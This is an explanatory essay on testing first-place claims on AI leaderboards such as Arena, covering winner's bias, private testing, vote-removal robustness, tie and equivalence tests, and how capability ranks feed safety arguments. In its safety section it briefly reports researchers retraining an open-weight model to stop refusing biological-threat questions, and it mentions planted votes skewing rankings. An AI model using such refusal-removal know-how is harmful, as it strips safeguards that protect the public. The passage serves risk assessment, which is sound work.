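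Real prompts usually have several tags, and combinations can separate the models more sharply. Grok-4 ranked last of the ten on a mix of tags typical of complex coding and first on a creative mix, and in both cases its interval contained only that rank. Qwen-Max ranked second on the coding mix (interval 1–3) and ninth on the creative mix (4–10). Someone who chose a coding model by picking the best creative one could do very badly, and an average over both kinds of prompt doesn't show this.

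How clearly a model leads can also depend on prompt length. In an older set of about 55,000 votes, GPT-4-1106 was clearly first of five models for prompts shorter than 240 tokens (words or pieces of words). For prompts longer than 1,127 tokens, any of the five could have held any position, so its lead on short prompts is little help to someone who works with long documents.

### Why the highest score tends to be too high

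Even if every score on the leaderboard is as likely to be too high as too low, the highest one will tend to be too high. A model comes first partly because it is good and partly because the error in its score happened to be positive.

The size of the effect is easy to calculate in a simple case. Suppose several models are equally good and each has a margin of ±10 points, like Carbon's in mid-November. With independent, bell-shaped errors, the winner's score behaves as follows:

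| Equally good models | Average excess in the highest score | Chance that the winner's 95% interval contains its true score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 points | 95% |
| 5 | 6 points | 88% |
| 10 | 8 points | 78% |
| 50 | 11 points | 28% |

With 50 candidates, the winner is usually a model whose error was unusually large, so its interval usually misses.

The excess is smaller when the margins of error are narrower, or when one model is truly well ahead and would win without luck. The top of Arena is somewhere in between, with several strong models close together and margins of error that differ a lot. Carbon's four-point lead over Argon is small compared with the excess in most rows of the table, though the table doesn't show how much of that lead was luck.

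An analyst can remove this bias by scoring the top model only on votes that arrive after it has come first, because those votes had no part in choosing it. Adding the new votes to the old ones also reduces the bias, but more slowly, because the lucky votes stay in the total.

### Private tests on Arena

The same selection can happen inside a company before the public sees any score. The main complaint in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) is that some developers could test several versions of a model anonymously on Arena and publish only the best. From votes collected between January and March 2025, Singh and colleagues counted 27 private versions from Meta before the release of Llama 4, and 10 from Google. Arena has a stake in the matter, and so do several of the researchers, who work at Cohere, a company that submits its own models to Arena.

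LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that its testing policy had been public since March 2024. It added that any developer could submit as many versions as capacity allowed, and that large companies submit more because they build more. Singh and colleagues found no private tests by academic labs and suspected that only some developers knew about the option. Both accounts could be true, because some developers may not have understood what the published policy permitted.

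Singh and colleagues also disagree with LMArena about the size of the gain. They simulated versions with scores scattered around 1200 and recorded the best one. They report a gain of about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. These can't both be right, because testing more versions can't reduce the expected maximum. LMArena correctly objected that the result depends on an arbitrary choice of how widely the scores vary. The simulation shows that the gain exists but is little help in estimating how large it was on Arena.

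LMArena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which fades as new votes arrive. The simple calculation above gives about the same figure. LMArena calls the boost minimal. It is small for a user, since 11 points correspond to winning 51.6% of the votes instead of 50%, but large for a first-place claim because it is almost three times Carbon's lead over Argon.

If the versions really differ, private testing helps a company find the one that people prefer, so part of the gain isn't luck. LMArena argues that a good benchmark should do this. That defence works only if the company then releases the version it tested, and Singh and colleagues point out that Arena gave no guarantee that the model on the leaderboard matched the one available to customers.

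LMArena planned to label a model's score "provisional" until the model had received 2,000 votes after release, but only if the developer had tested more than 10 versions in parallel. By the calculation above, testing 10 versions produces about two-thirds of the excess that testing 50 does, so a developer could test 10 versions, avoid the label, and keep most of the benefit.

### One model, two scores

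*The Leaderboard Illusion* describes an experiment from March 2025 in which Singh and colleagues sent Arena two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a Cohere model, without disclosing that they were the same. One copy scored 1069 and the other 1052, and four other models ranked between them.

LMArena replied that the intervals overlapped and that the gap was ordinary noise. Testing the difference directly is better than checking for overlap, and that result is also consistent with noise. Each copy's score had a margin of about 21 points, so the margin on the difference was about 30, well above the 17-point gap. LMArena also complained that the paper left out the intervals, although the May 2025 version includes them.

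The result shows how far an ordinary amount of noise can move a model in the ranking, and isn't evidence of a fault in the scores. The two copies could easily have tied under Arena's old shared ranks, but its current raw ranks would put them five places apart. Anyone who had published only the higher-scoring copy would have gained those places without improving the model.

A second pair, two versions of Aya-Vision-32B, scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models ranked between them. The margin of error on the difference is about 34 points, so the 38-point gap is barely statistically significant. Choosing the higher-scoring version was probably a real improvement, at least for the people who vote on Arena.

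### Training on the leaderboard's own prompts

A company can also raise its score by learning what Arena's users ask. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of Arena's data and Google 19.2%, because their models appeared in more comparisons. They also trained versions of a model with different shares of Arena data in the training mix. Raising that share from zero to 70% increased the win rate on ArenaHard, a benchmark built from Arena prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%. The benefit on other tasks was limited.

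LMArena answered that ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and an AI judge, so the experiment doesn't measure what would happen with Arena's human voters. That's a fair objection to the size of the effect, but some advantage is still plausible, because a model trained on the kinds of prompts in a test should do better on that test. A margin of error doesn't account for this advantage, since a larger sample of the same prompts would show it too.

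The two sides disagreed less about retired models. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of 243 public models had practically stopped appearing in comparisons, although Arena officially listed only 47 as retired. This can distort Bradley-Terry scores, because the chains of opponents linking old models to new ones become less reliable if the two groups stop meeting while the kinds of prompts change. LMArena said it would mark retired models explicitly.

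### How few votes can change the leader

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model*, looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change first place. Because trying every possible set would take far too long, they estimated how much each vote contributed to the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes, and refitted all the scores to confirm that the order had changed. The refit ensures that the reported changes are real, but the method can miss a smaller set of votes that would also change first place.

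The table shows how many votes they had to remove. The last column uses rank (upper bound), and any change in the group that shares first place counts.

| Votes | Total | To change the leader by score | To change the group in first place by intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 57,477 | 2 | 29 |
| Vision Arena | 29,845 | 28 | 125 |
| Search Arena | 24,469 | 61 | 25 |
| Webdev Arena | 10,501 | 18 | 160 |
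| MT-bench, human judges | 3,355 | 92 | 92 |

On Chatbot Arena, removing two votes moved first place from GPT-4-0125-preview to GPT-4-1106-preview, which had lost one of those votes to the 43rd-ranked model and the other to the 45th. Such losses have a large effect because a vote shifts the scores more when its result is more surprising. If a model has a 76% chance of winning, a loss lowers its score about three times as much as a win raises it.

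In a close race, it is normal for removing a small percentage of the votes to reverse the order, even two out of 57,477. Suppose A beats B by 5,098 votes to 4,902, a lead just large enough to be statistically significant. Removing 197 of A's wins, or 2% of all the votes, reverses the order. With a million votes, a lead that is just significant disappears after about 1,960 removals, or 0.2%. The percentage falls as the number of votes grows, even though the evidence is equally strong. MT-bench's smaller number of votes may therefore account for part of its apparent robustness, which Huang and colleagues attribute to its expert judges and carefully designed questions.

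Only two removals were needed, which suggests that the top two models were practically level. A tie test would probably have shown this too. Random removal also suggests they were close. When Huang and colleagues dropped 1% of the Chatbot Arena votes at random, the leader stayed first in 77 of 100 trials, compared with all 100 in every other dataset.

Removals can also change shared ranks based on intervals, and on Search Arena it took fewer to change these ranks than to change the plain order. An overlap rule has a sharp cutoff, so a model just outside the group in first place can join it when the end of one interval moves slightly.

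The check is most useful when votes aren't independent. The usual intervals treat each vote as a separate draw from a large population, but Huang and colleagues note that the same person may judge many prompts. As with the reworded MMLU questions, a hundred votes from one person are less informative than a hundred from different people. Some votes may also be dishonest. Huang and colleagues cite research in which a few hundred planted votes, among 1.7 million, significantly changed the top rankings on Chatbot Arena.

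Another advantage is that someone can read the votes that decided first place. When GPT-5.1 was asked to judge the two decisive Chatbot Arena votes, it classified both as atypical of what users would prefer. That is a reason to examine the votes more closely but a poor reason to delete them, because some people do have unusual tastes. Removing odd votes only where they hurt one model would also let the analyst choose the winner.

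## Testing a first-place claim step by step

The claim "Gemini 4 Carbon is first on Arena's text leaderboard" was true for the week of 16 to 22 November 2026 in the sense that Carbon had the highest score. Checking whether it holds in any stronger sense takes a table with margins of error and about ten minutes with a calculator.

### Getting the table right

These are the top ten from IT之家's digest for that week, with the intervals worked out from the margins.

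| Position | Model | Company | Score | Interval | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 1527 ± 10 | 1517–1537 | 4,262 |
| 2 | Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 1520 ± 5 | 1515–1525 | 27,193 |
| 3 | Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 1513 ± 9 | 1504–1522 | 5,555 |
| 4 | Muse Wonder | Meta | 1511 ± 6 | 1505–1517 | 16,158 |
| 5 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 1506 ± 6 | 1500–1512 | 18,286 |
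| 6 | Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 1504 ± 4 | 1500–1508 | 45,315 |
| 7 | Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 1503 ± 9 | 1494–1512 | 5,216 |
| 8 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | 1503 ± 3 | 1500–1506 | 84,188 |
| 9 | Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 1503 ± 5 | 1498–1508 | 22,408 |
| 10 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 1501 ± 4 | 1497–1505 | 64,074 |

The leaderboard's own copy is worth looking for, because second-hand tables can contain mistakes. For example, IT之家's digest for the week before listed a task success rate of "0% ±0%" for each of the top three agents, which can't be right. Arena's page for 22 November lists the same ten models, but five of the scores differ by a point. Neon has 1512 instead of 1513, and Muse Wonder has 1512 instead of 1511. 杨 gives Carbon 1528 on the same day's leaderboard. Presumably people copied the numbers at slightly different times.

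The copies also list different versions of Neon, with the "xHigh" reasoning setting on Arena's page and "High" in IT之家's copy. Arena's page doesn't show margins of error, so the calculations below use IT之家's figures, and also Arena's where the difference matters.

Argon gained about 6,400 votes in a week, while Carbon's total fell by 11. Carbon's total on the web-development leaderboard fell too, so Arena seems to have stopped collecting votes on Carbon, at least for now. If so, waiting won't narrow Carbon's margin of ±10.

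### How many models share first place

Argon is 7 points behind Carbon. If the errors in the two scores are independent, the margin of error on the difference is √(10² + 5²), or 11.2 points, so the two models are tied. Neon is 14 points behind Carbon, with a margin of error of √(10² + 9²), or 13.45 points. Neon's gap is 2.04 standard errors, which gives a one-sided p-value of 0.021.

The table shows the limits from Holm's procedure for a total error allowance of 5% and of 2.5%.

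| Rival | Gap to Carbon | Margin on the gap | One-sided p-value | Limit at 5% | Limit at 2.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six Anthropic models | 21 to 26 | 10.4 to 13.5 | under 0.0003 | 0.0056 to 0.0125 | 0.0028 to 0.0063 |
| Muse Wonder | 16 | 11.7 | 0.0036 | 0.0167 | 0.0083 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 14 | 13.5 | 0.021 | 0.025 | 0.0125 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 7 | 11.2 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.025 |

At 5%, only Argon is tied with Carbon, but at 2.5%, Neon is too. Adding the other 417 models on the leaderboard wouldn't change either result.

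The 2.5% version is better for this claim, since Carbon is in the test only because it came first. When two models are equally good, a one-sided 5% test of whichever scored higher will produce a false winner 10% of the time. Using 2.5% reduces this to 5%.

A stricter approach is to test every pair among the ten models in both directions, with all 90 one-sided tests in a single run. When the run reaches Carbon and Muse Wonder, the limit is still only about 0.0006. Their p-value of 0.0036 is above that, so Muse Wonder is also tied for first. Doing the same with all 427 models would take 181,902 tests, and all six Anthropic models in the top ten would also stay in contention. Much of that added caution comes from comparisons that are irrelevant to first place, such as the one between 200th and 300th.

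The overlap test also gives a group of four, though only just, because Muse Wonder's interval ends at 1517, exactly where Carbon's begins.

Chaining the overlaps ties all ten models, because Muse Wonder's interval overlaps those of the Anthropic models below it. In Arena's longer table from the week before, the chain runs unbroken from Carbon to the model in 314th place, which has 1274 points. Carbon would win about 81% of the votes against that model, so it would be unreasonable to call them joint first.

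### Carbon's position under each rule

With four models tied, Carbon is first under standard competition and dense ranking, fourth under modified competition ranking, and 2.5th under fractional ranking. Ordinal ranking gives the four models separate places from 1 to 4, and Carbon comes first if score breaks the tie. The same goes for the other groups:

| How ties are decided | Models tied for first | Standard or dense | Modified | Fractional |
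|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw rank | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Holm against the leader, 5% | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Holm against the leader, 2.5% | 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Holm on all pairs of the ten | 4 | 1 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Overlapping intervals | 4 | 1 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Chained overlaps, top ten only | 10 | 1 | 10 | 5.5 |

In the column for standard and dense ranking, a top-scoring model is always first, however many others share the place, so checking a first-place claim against those rules adds no information. Modified competition ranking is the useful check because it puts a model first only if no other model shares the top score, and in that case the other four rules also put it first. A reader who wants to know whether a first place holds under every numbering rule therefore only has to count the models with the top score.

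Carbon fails that check under every test in the table except raw rank, so its claim to be alone in first place doesn't depend on which of the other tests is used. That choice does affect whether Neon and Muse Wonder can be called joint first.

### When a single point decides

Meta's share of first place depends on rounding. Carbon's lower end and Muse Wonder's upper end are both 1517 in whole numbers. Each is the sum or difference of two rounded figures, so its true value could be anywhere from 1516 to 1518. The models tie if the two ends are exactly equal, but a difference of a tenth of a point could separate them.

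Arena's figures suggest a tie. Muse Wonder has 1512 points, so with an unchanged margin of ±6 its range would extend to 1518. The week before, Arena gave Muse Wonder a rank spread of 1 to 8, so Meta could have been first by Arena's calculation. Settling the question requires the decimals, and the obvious place to look for them is Arena's published leaderboard dataset.

Neon's position is almost as sensitive to small changes. It falls out of the 5% group because its gap of 14 points exceeds 13.45, but with rounding the true gap could be anywhere from 13 to 15. At 2.5% the gap would have to exceed about 15.4, so Neon stays in the group unless the true margins are also smaller than the rounded ones. Neon is also new, and its score has already moved. On 18 November Arena had it at 1518, only 8 points behind Carbon, and four days later its score had dropped by about six points.

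These calculations treat the errors in the scores as independent, which isn't quite true because Arena fits all the scores together. Even a small correlation could change the result for Neon. If its errors and Carbon's had a correlation of about 0.17, the 2.5% test would separate them, while a correlation of about −0.08 would tie them even at 5%. Argon's result is less sensitive, because it stays tied with Carbon at either level as long as the correlation is below roughly 0.55.

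Another test is to leave out draws. When Arena excludes them from the mid-November votes, Carbon scores 1550 ± 13, Argon 1547 ± 7 and Muse Wonder 1533 ± 8. The order of the top three is the same, and Carbon and Argon each still have a rank spread of 1 to 3. So the tie between them doesn't depend on how Arena counts draws.

### Claims about companies

The claim that Google is first on Arena's text leaderboard is easier to support than the claim that Carbon is first. It requires at least one Google model to be better than every other company's models. A tie between Carbon and Argon doesn't weaken the claim, because Google made both.

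The relevant comparison is therefore with Muse Wonder, the best model from another company. Carbon leads it by 16 points, with a margin of error of 11.7, and Holm's procedure separates them at both 5% and 2.5%. But the test on all pairs doesn't separate them, and their intervals touch. The results partly support Google's first place, and a careful writer would say that Google probably has the best-scoring text model, which is a stronger claim than one can make for Carbon alone.

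The claim that Google swept the top three, which 杨 reported, has much weaker support. It requires Neon to beat Muse Wonder, but Neon's lead is 2 points in IT之家's table and zero in Arena's rounded scores, both within the margin of 10.8. Claude Opus 5.5, in fifth place, is only 7 points behind Neon, where the margin is also 10.8. The data show only that Google has the three highest scores.

Arena's web-development leaderboard, where people vote on websites that models build, is a cleaner example of the difference. These are the top five for the same week, from IT之家:

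| Position | Model | Company | Score | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 1824 ± 16 | 1808–1840 |
| 2 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 1819 ± 11 | 1808–1830 |
| 3 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Anthropic | 1772 ± 9 | 1763–1781 |
| 4 | Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 1769 ± 15 | 1754–1784 |
| 5 | GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 1766 ± 15 | 1751–1781 |

The claim that Fable 5.2 is first fails the test because its 5-point lead over Opus 5.5 is smaller than the margin of error on the difference, which is √(16² + 11²), or 19.4 points. A 5-point lead means winning 50.7% of the votes between the two.

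The claim "An Anthropic model is first" holds under every test, because each test gives a leading group of two models, both Anthropic's. Both leaders' intervals start at 1808, and no other model's interval goes above 1784. Opus 5.5, the lower of the two, is 50 points ahead of Carbon, with a margin of 18.6. Chaining adds no other models to the group, because no interval extends into the gap between 1784 and 1808.

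The evidence for the model-level claim had looked much stronger a week earlier. IT之家 reported scores of 1838 ± 21 for Fable 5.2 and 1815 ± 12 for Opus 5.5, and called the 23-point lead a clear advantage. The margin of error on the difference was 24.2 points, which gives a one-sided p-value of 0.031, so the lead passes a one-sided test at the 5% level but not at 2.5%. Then Fable 5.2 received about 800 more votes, and most of the lead disappeared. Anyone who had chosen the 5% test because the model could pass it would have had to withdraw the claim within a week.

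Falls of this kind are common among new models. According to 杨, Argon entered the text leaderboard in the autumn with 1525 points, Muse Wonder with 1513 and Claude Opus 5.5 with 1509, and all three have fallen since. This is probably partly because a model attracts attention when its first votes happen to be favorable. A week-old first place therefore deserves some suspicion, even when the arithmetic supports it.

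Sometimes one model is clearly first, as on LMArena's *WebDev Leaderboard* (2025) for 23 December. An Anthropic model had 1520 ± 12 points, and the next model, from OpenAI, had 1484 ± 17. The 36-point lead was well outside the margin of 20.8, and the intervals didn't overlap. The leader's rank spread was 1 to 1, while each of the next four models could have been anywhere from second to fifth.

Company-level claims favour companies that list many models, since each extra entry is another chance of a lucky high score. They also don't help a buyer much, because someone who wants to build websites with an Anthropic model still has to choose between Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5.

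### A lead that survives

Fable 5.2 has a much stronger case for first place on Arena's agent leaderboard. The score there is a percentage that IT之家 calls "net improvement", based on signals from real sessions instead of votes. In the week of 16 to 22 November, Fable 5.2 scored 27.44% ± 3.0, Claude Opus 5.5 19.12% and Gemini 4 Neon 18.29%.

IT之家's text gives a margin only for the leader, Fable 5.2, but the lead can still be tested without the others. Fable 5.2's interval starts at 24.44%, so Opus 5.5 would need a margin of at least 5.3 points to overlap it, and Neon would need at least 6.1. Opus 5.5's margin the week before was 2.04 points. If it was about the same this time, the margin on the difference between Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 is √(3.0² + 2.04²), or 3.6 points, and the lead of 8.3 points is more than twice that.

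The previous week's figures also support this, with 30.48% ± 3.07 for Fable 5.2 and 19.51% ± 2.04 for Opus 5.5. So Fable 5.2 is almost certainly alone in the leading group, which makes it first under all five numbering rules. The evidence is incomplete only for Neon, which was new that week and might have an unusually wide margin.

Second place on the same leaderboard is less clear than first. IT之家 describes Opus 5.5 and Neon as close, with the gap between them inside their intervals. 杨 reports an index version of the agent leaderboard on which Neon is second. Fable 5.2 leads both versions.

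A model can lead under every tie rule and still owe its lead to what goes into the score. Arena's *Coding Index* (2026) ranks agents on coding work, using about a million sessions with 69 models, and on 22 November Fable 5.2 led it by 107 points. The index combines four signals: task completion, praise versus complaints, how well the model follows corrections, and how reliably it uses the command line. On task completion alone, Claude Sonnet 5.5 is first with 1346 points, followed by Fable 5.2 with 1338 and Opus 5.5 with 1334. Arena's page gives no margins of error for these scores, but the 12 points between first and third are a poor basis for naming a winner.

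It is therefore fine to write "Fable 5.2 leads Arena's coding index" but not "Fable 5.2 is the best at finishing coding tasks." A position from September also doesn't measure the same thing as one from November, because Arena redefined its signal for following corrections on 30 September and its signal for command-line use on 12 October. Arena noted that many models moved after the second change.

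### "But I have to pick one"

One objection is that a developer who needs a single model for a product still has to choose when Carbon and Argon are tied, and Carbon's higher score is a reason to choose it. Arena makes a related point when it calls the raw ranking its "current best estimate" of the true order.

The objection is right for a choice between two otherwise identical models. Carbon's lead of 7 points is 1.23 standard errors. If any score was equally plausible for either model before the votes came in, that lead gives an 89% chance that Carbon is better than Argon and about an 88% chance that it is the best of all ten. The two models are tied under a test at the 5% level, but these odds are still a good reason to choose Carbon.

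Picking Carbon also risks little, because if it is the worse of the two, it is probably worse by very little. Averaged over all the possibilities, someone who picks Carbon loses 0.3 points compared with someone who knows the true order, or about four votes in 10,000. A significance test guards against announcing differences that don't exist, but someone who must choose one of the two anyway doesn't need that protection.

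The 89% is too generous, though, because Carbon's score is the highest of ten and one of the least precise. The usual correction pulls every score towards the average of the group, and pulls harder on scores with wide margins. The ten scores average 1509. After subtracting the noise, the models' true scores seem to scatter around that average with a standard deviation of about 8 points. With SE for a model's standard error, the corrected score is:

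corrected score = 1509 + (score − 1509) × 8² / (8² + SE²)

Carbon's score has a standard error of 5.1 points, so it keeps 71% of its distance from the average and ends up at about 1522. Argon's score has a standard error of 2.6 points, so it keeps 91% and ends up at about 1519. Carbon still leads, but by 3 points instead of 7, and its chance of being better than Argon falls to about 70%.

If the true scores varied by only 4 points, the order would flip, with corrected scores of about 1516 for Carbon and 1517 for Argon. The model with the top score is the best guess when all the margins are equal, but a model with a few thousand votes can have the top score and still be a worse guess than the well-measured model below it. Ten models picked from the top of a leaderboard give only a rough estimate of how much true scores vary, so this result is more a reason to be cautious about Carbon's lead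 than a reason to rank Argon first.

The larger problem with taking the top score is that real models always differ in other ways, such as price. On Arena's page, the median cost per task is $0.05 for Carbon and $0.03 for Argon, so 10,000 tasks would cost about $200 more with Carbon. If Carbon's 7-point lead is real, users would prefer its answer to Argon's about 5,100 times out of 10,000. Some developers would pay for that and others wouldn't. When models are tied, a developer can reasonably choose between them based on price, speed or an existing contract.

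Even a real lead may not justify choosing the top model. On the coding index, the median task costs $33.11 and takes an hour with Fable 5.2. With Opus 5.5, in second place, it costs $8.60 and takes 26 minutes. With Carbon, in seventh, it costs $2.17. A company with a few very hard problems should probably pay for the leader, but one with thousands of routine fixes should at least try the others first.

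Choosing the model with the top score is right when the buyer has to choose now, the models cost about the same, the margins are similar, the leaderboard's tasks resemble the buyer's, and a wrong choice is easy to reverse. When those conditions fail, it is better to treat the leading group as a shortlist and test its members on the buyer's own work.

None of this establishes that Carbon is the best text model. "We chose Carbon because it had the highest score" may accurately explain a decision, but the votes imply only a 70% to 88% probability that Carbon is best, and that range doesn't account for whether the voters asked the right questions. A purchasing rule that requires "the model ranked first" treats the highest score as proof that a model is best, and would exclude Argon for a difference that most users would never notice.

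### A checklist

1. Write the claim out in full, with the model and its reasoning setting (or the company), the leaderboard, the category and the date.
2. Find the leaderboard's own table. Note the scores, the margins of error and the number of votes, and check whether the margins are for 95% or some other level.
3. Find out what the leaderboard counts as a tie and how it numbers tied models.
4. For each close rival, compare the gap with the square root of the sum of the squared margins. This is enough when there are one or two rivals. With more, run Holm's procedure at 2.5%.
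5. Count the models that the test can't separate from the leader. If the answer is none, the model is first under all five numbering rules.
6. If there are others, see whether they all come from one company. If so, the company-level claim holds even though the model-level claim fails.
7. Move each score and each margin by half a point in the direction that hurts the claim. If the result changes, it depends on rounding, so look for the decimals.
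8. Look at the week before and the week after. Be wary of a leader that is new or has few votes.
9. Change the settings that the leaderboard offers, such as the treatment of draws or the choice of signal, and see whether the same model leads.

The last step is to word the claim to match the result. In the table below, a claim survives if every tie test supports it, and partly survives if the more careful tests disagree. It fails if only the raw order of the scores supports it. All examples are for the week of 16 to 22 November 2026.

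| Claim | Result | Wording that the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 is first on Arena's agent leaderboard | survives, if the unpublished margins are ordinary | "Claude Fable 5.2 ranked first on Arena's agent leaderboard, clearly ahead of the next model." |
| An Anthropic model is first on the web-development leaderboard | survives | "Anthropic's two best models lead Arena's web-development leaderboard, and the votes don't show which of them is better." |
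| Google is first on the text leaderboard | partly survives | "A Google model has the highest score on Arena's text leaderboard. Meta's best model is probably behind, but some tests count it as tied." |
| Gemini 4 Carbon is first on the text leaderboard | fails | "Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest score on Arena's text leaderboard, in a statistical tie with at least one other Google model." |
| Claude Fable 5.2 is first on the web-development leaderboard | fails | "Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 are tied for first on Arena's web-development leaderboard." |
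| Google has the three best text models | fails | "Google's models have the three highest scores on Arena's text leaderboard, but third place is too close to call." |

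## Judging safety claims based on a capability rank

A model's rank can support a claim about how dangerous it is only if certain other facts hold. A company may argue that its new model adds no new danger because it isn't first, or that it adds very little because it is level with models already on the market. A critic may argue that a model must be the most dangerous because it is first. Regulators and AI companies already rely on versions of all three arguments.

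### "It isn't first, so it adds no new danger"

Suppose a company argues that its model is safe to release because it ranks fifth on a general leaderboard, and anyone with bad intentions would use one of the four models ranked above it. The company is assuming that the leaderboard measures the dangerous ability. A model could rank fifth on Arena's text leaderboard or on Epoch's index and still be the best at finding flaws in other people's software.

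General ability is a fair guide to dangerous ability, though. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tested gpt-oss, an OpenAI model that anyone can download. OpenAI had roughly halved the biology-related data in its training, so the researchers expected it to do worse on biology tests than o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability. The two did about equally well. A general score predicted the dangerous ability even though OpenAI had tried to weaken it, but this is only one pair of models, both from the same company.

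The argument also depends on the four better models being available to the same people on the same terms. The fifth model may be the most useful to a criminal if it is a free download, while the other four refuse dangerous requests and their companies can ban abusers.

A downloadable model's rank can also mislead, because an attacker can retrain the model. On a set of questions about creating biological threats, the released gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer. Wallace and colleagues then trained a copy to stop refusing and to use biology sources on the web, and the retrained copy scored higher than human experts. A ranking of released versions would have put gpt-oss at the bottom on that test.

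The argument holds if the same people can already use a model that is better at the dangerous task and has no stronger safeguards, and if retraining the new model wouldn't make it as good at that task.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) relies on this reasoning in one clause. Companies can voluntarily follow the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Those that sign its safety chapter promise to protect their most advanced models from theft, but a model is exempt if its capabilities are "inferior to the capabilities of at least one model" that anyone can download.

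The logic is sound for theft, since few people would steal a model when a better one is free. But a company could read "capabilities" as an average, and a model that is worse overall but better at designing pathogens is still worth stealing. The exemption makes sense only if the model is inferior in every ability a thief might want, and the Code's instruction to interpret its commitments in light of the risks supports that reading.

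### "It is level with models already released, so the added risk is small"

This argument also requires that the leaderboard measure the dangerous ability and that the models be close. A statistical tie doesn't show that they are close.

In November, for example, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon were tied on Arena's text leaderboard, although Carbon was 7 points ahead, with a standard error of 5.7 points. The votes were equally consistent with a 14-point lead for Carbon and with no lead.

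Showing that two models are practically equal takes an equivalence test, which starts from the assumption that they differ by an amount that matters and looks for evidence that they don't. With *d* for the observed gap and *δ* for the largest gap that wouldn't matter (an indifference margin, chosen in advance), it works as follows:

1. Calculate the 90% interval for the gap, *d* ± 1.645 × SE.
2. If the whole interval lies between −*δ* and +*δ*, the models are equal within the margin.
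3. If any part of it lies outside, nobody has shown that they are equal.

The interval is 90% instead of 95% because the method combines two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one for each end.

For Carbon and Argon, the interval is 7 ± 1.645 × 5.7, or about −2 to 16 points. The upper end is above the 10-point margin, so the votes don't show that the two models are equal. The two models would pass with a margin of 17 points, but the margin has to be chosen before seeing the result.

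Tie tests and equivalence tests respond to extra data in opposite ways. This table shows what would happen if both models had more or fewer votes:

| Votes for both models | Standard error of the gap | Gaps that count as a tie | Gaps that pass as equal within 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| a quarter as many | 11.4 | up to 22.3 | none |
| as many as in November | 5.7 | up to 11.2 | up to 0.6 |
| four times as many | 2.9 | up to 5.6 | up to 5.3 |
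| sixteen times as many | 1.4 | up to 2.8 | up to 7.7 |

A tie is easier to get with less data, so if ties counted as evidence of safety, a company could make its model look safer by testing it less. Under an equivalence test, having too little data counts against the company instead. At a gap of 7 points, Carbon and Argon would need almost ten times as many votes to pass.

In the last row, a gap of 5 points is both statistically significant and small enough to ignore.

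A safety claim usually needs only half of the test, because the concern is that the new model is more capable than the old one. If Argon were the accepted model and Carbon the new one, Carbon could be up to 16 points better, so it would fail. If Carbon were the accepted model and Argon the new one, Argon could be at most about 2 points better, so it would pass. The same tie can therefore support a safety claim about one model but not the other.

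(Ten points on Arena is a margin in users' preferences. A test of biology skills would need its own margin, set by someone who knows how much extra skill would matter.)

Even if two models really are equal, the new one is only as safe as the old one. If people can already download a dangerous model, a second one like it may add little risk, but that doesn't make it safe. The second model may also add more risk than you would expect from the scores. Wallace and colleagues point out that models with equal scores can differ in how easy they are to retrain or run.

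A rule that lets each new model score up to 10 points above the last one released would also allow a 200-point gain over twenty releases. The newest model would then win 76% of the votes against the first, even though every release had passed. Comparing each new model with the same old one prevents this, provided the baseline changes only after a full assessment of the model that replaces it.

The argument holds when the test measures the dangerous ability, the models pass an equivalence test, and the older model either is safe or will stay available whatever the company does. If the older model is unsafe but will stay available, the argument supports only the claim that the release adds little risk.

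### "It is first, so it is the most dangerous"

This argument also depends on what the leaderboard measures and on the size of the gap in scores. For example, Carbon's 7-point lead over Argon is a poor reason to call Carbon more dangerous.

It also confuses being ahead with being dangerous. In April 2025, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on severe risks, described its most advanced models as not "yet capable enough to pose severe risks" in areas like biology and cybersecurity, even without safeguards. If that was right, a model could have led every leaderboard without posing such risks. Once several models can help an amateur make a weapon, all of them are dangerous, even if one ranks only fifth.

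For this reason, companies' safety policies mostly rely on thresholds, which are levels of ability that call for stronger safeguards. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, lists twelve companies with such policies. Every policy METR studied for the first edition used thresholds. OpenAI calls its thresholds High and Critical. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) reports that by July 2026 OpenAI was treating GPT-5.6 as High for cybersecurity. Under OpenAI's policy, that label should trigger tighter security whatever the model's rank.

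The argument does hold if the test measures the dangerous ability itself, one model is clearly ahead, and all the models have equally strong safeguards. Even then, it shows only which tested model is most dangerous, and only for that ability.

A weaker version is useful for deciding which models to examine. A model with the highest general ability is a likely place to find dangerous abilities that nobody has tested for yet. The AI Act takes this approach when it defines "high-impact capabilities" as those that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced" general-purpose models. Since "match" presumably includes ties, a loose tie test would bring more models under scrutiny here, whereas in the argument from equality it exempts them from scrutiny.

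Being first may also carry a risk that no test of the model can measure. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argues that a leading company has more influence on its rivals' safety practices, but he admits in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Presumably even a lead that is mostly luck can have this effect, because rivals react to the announcement.

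### What absolute tests leave out

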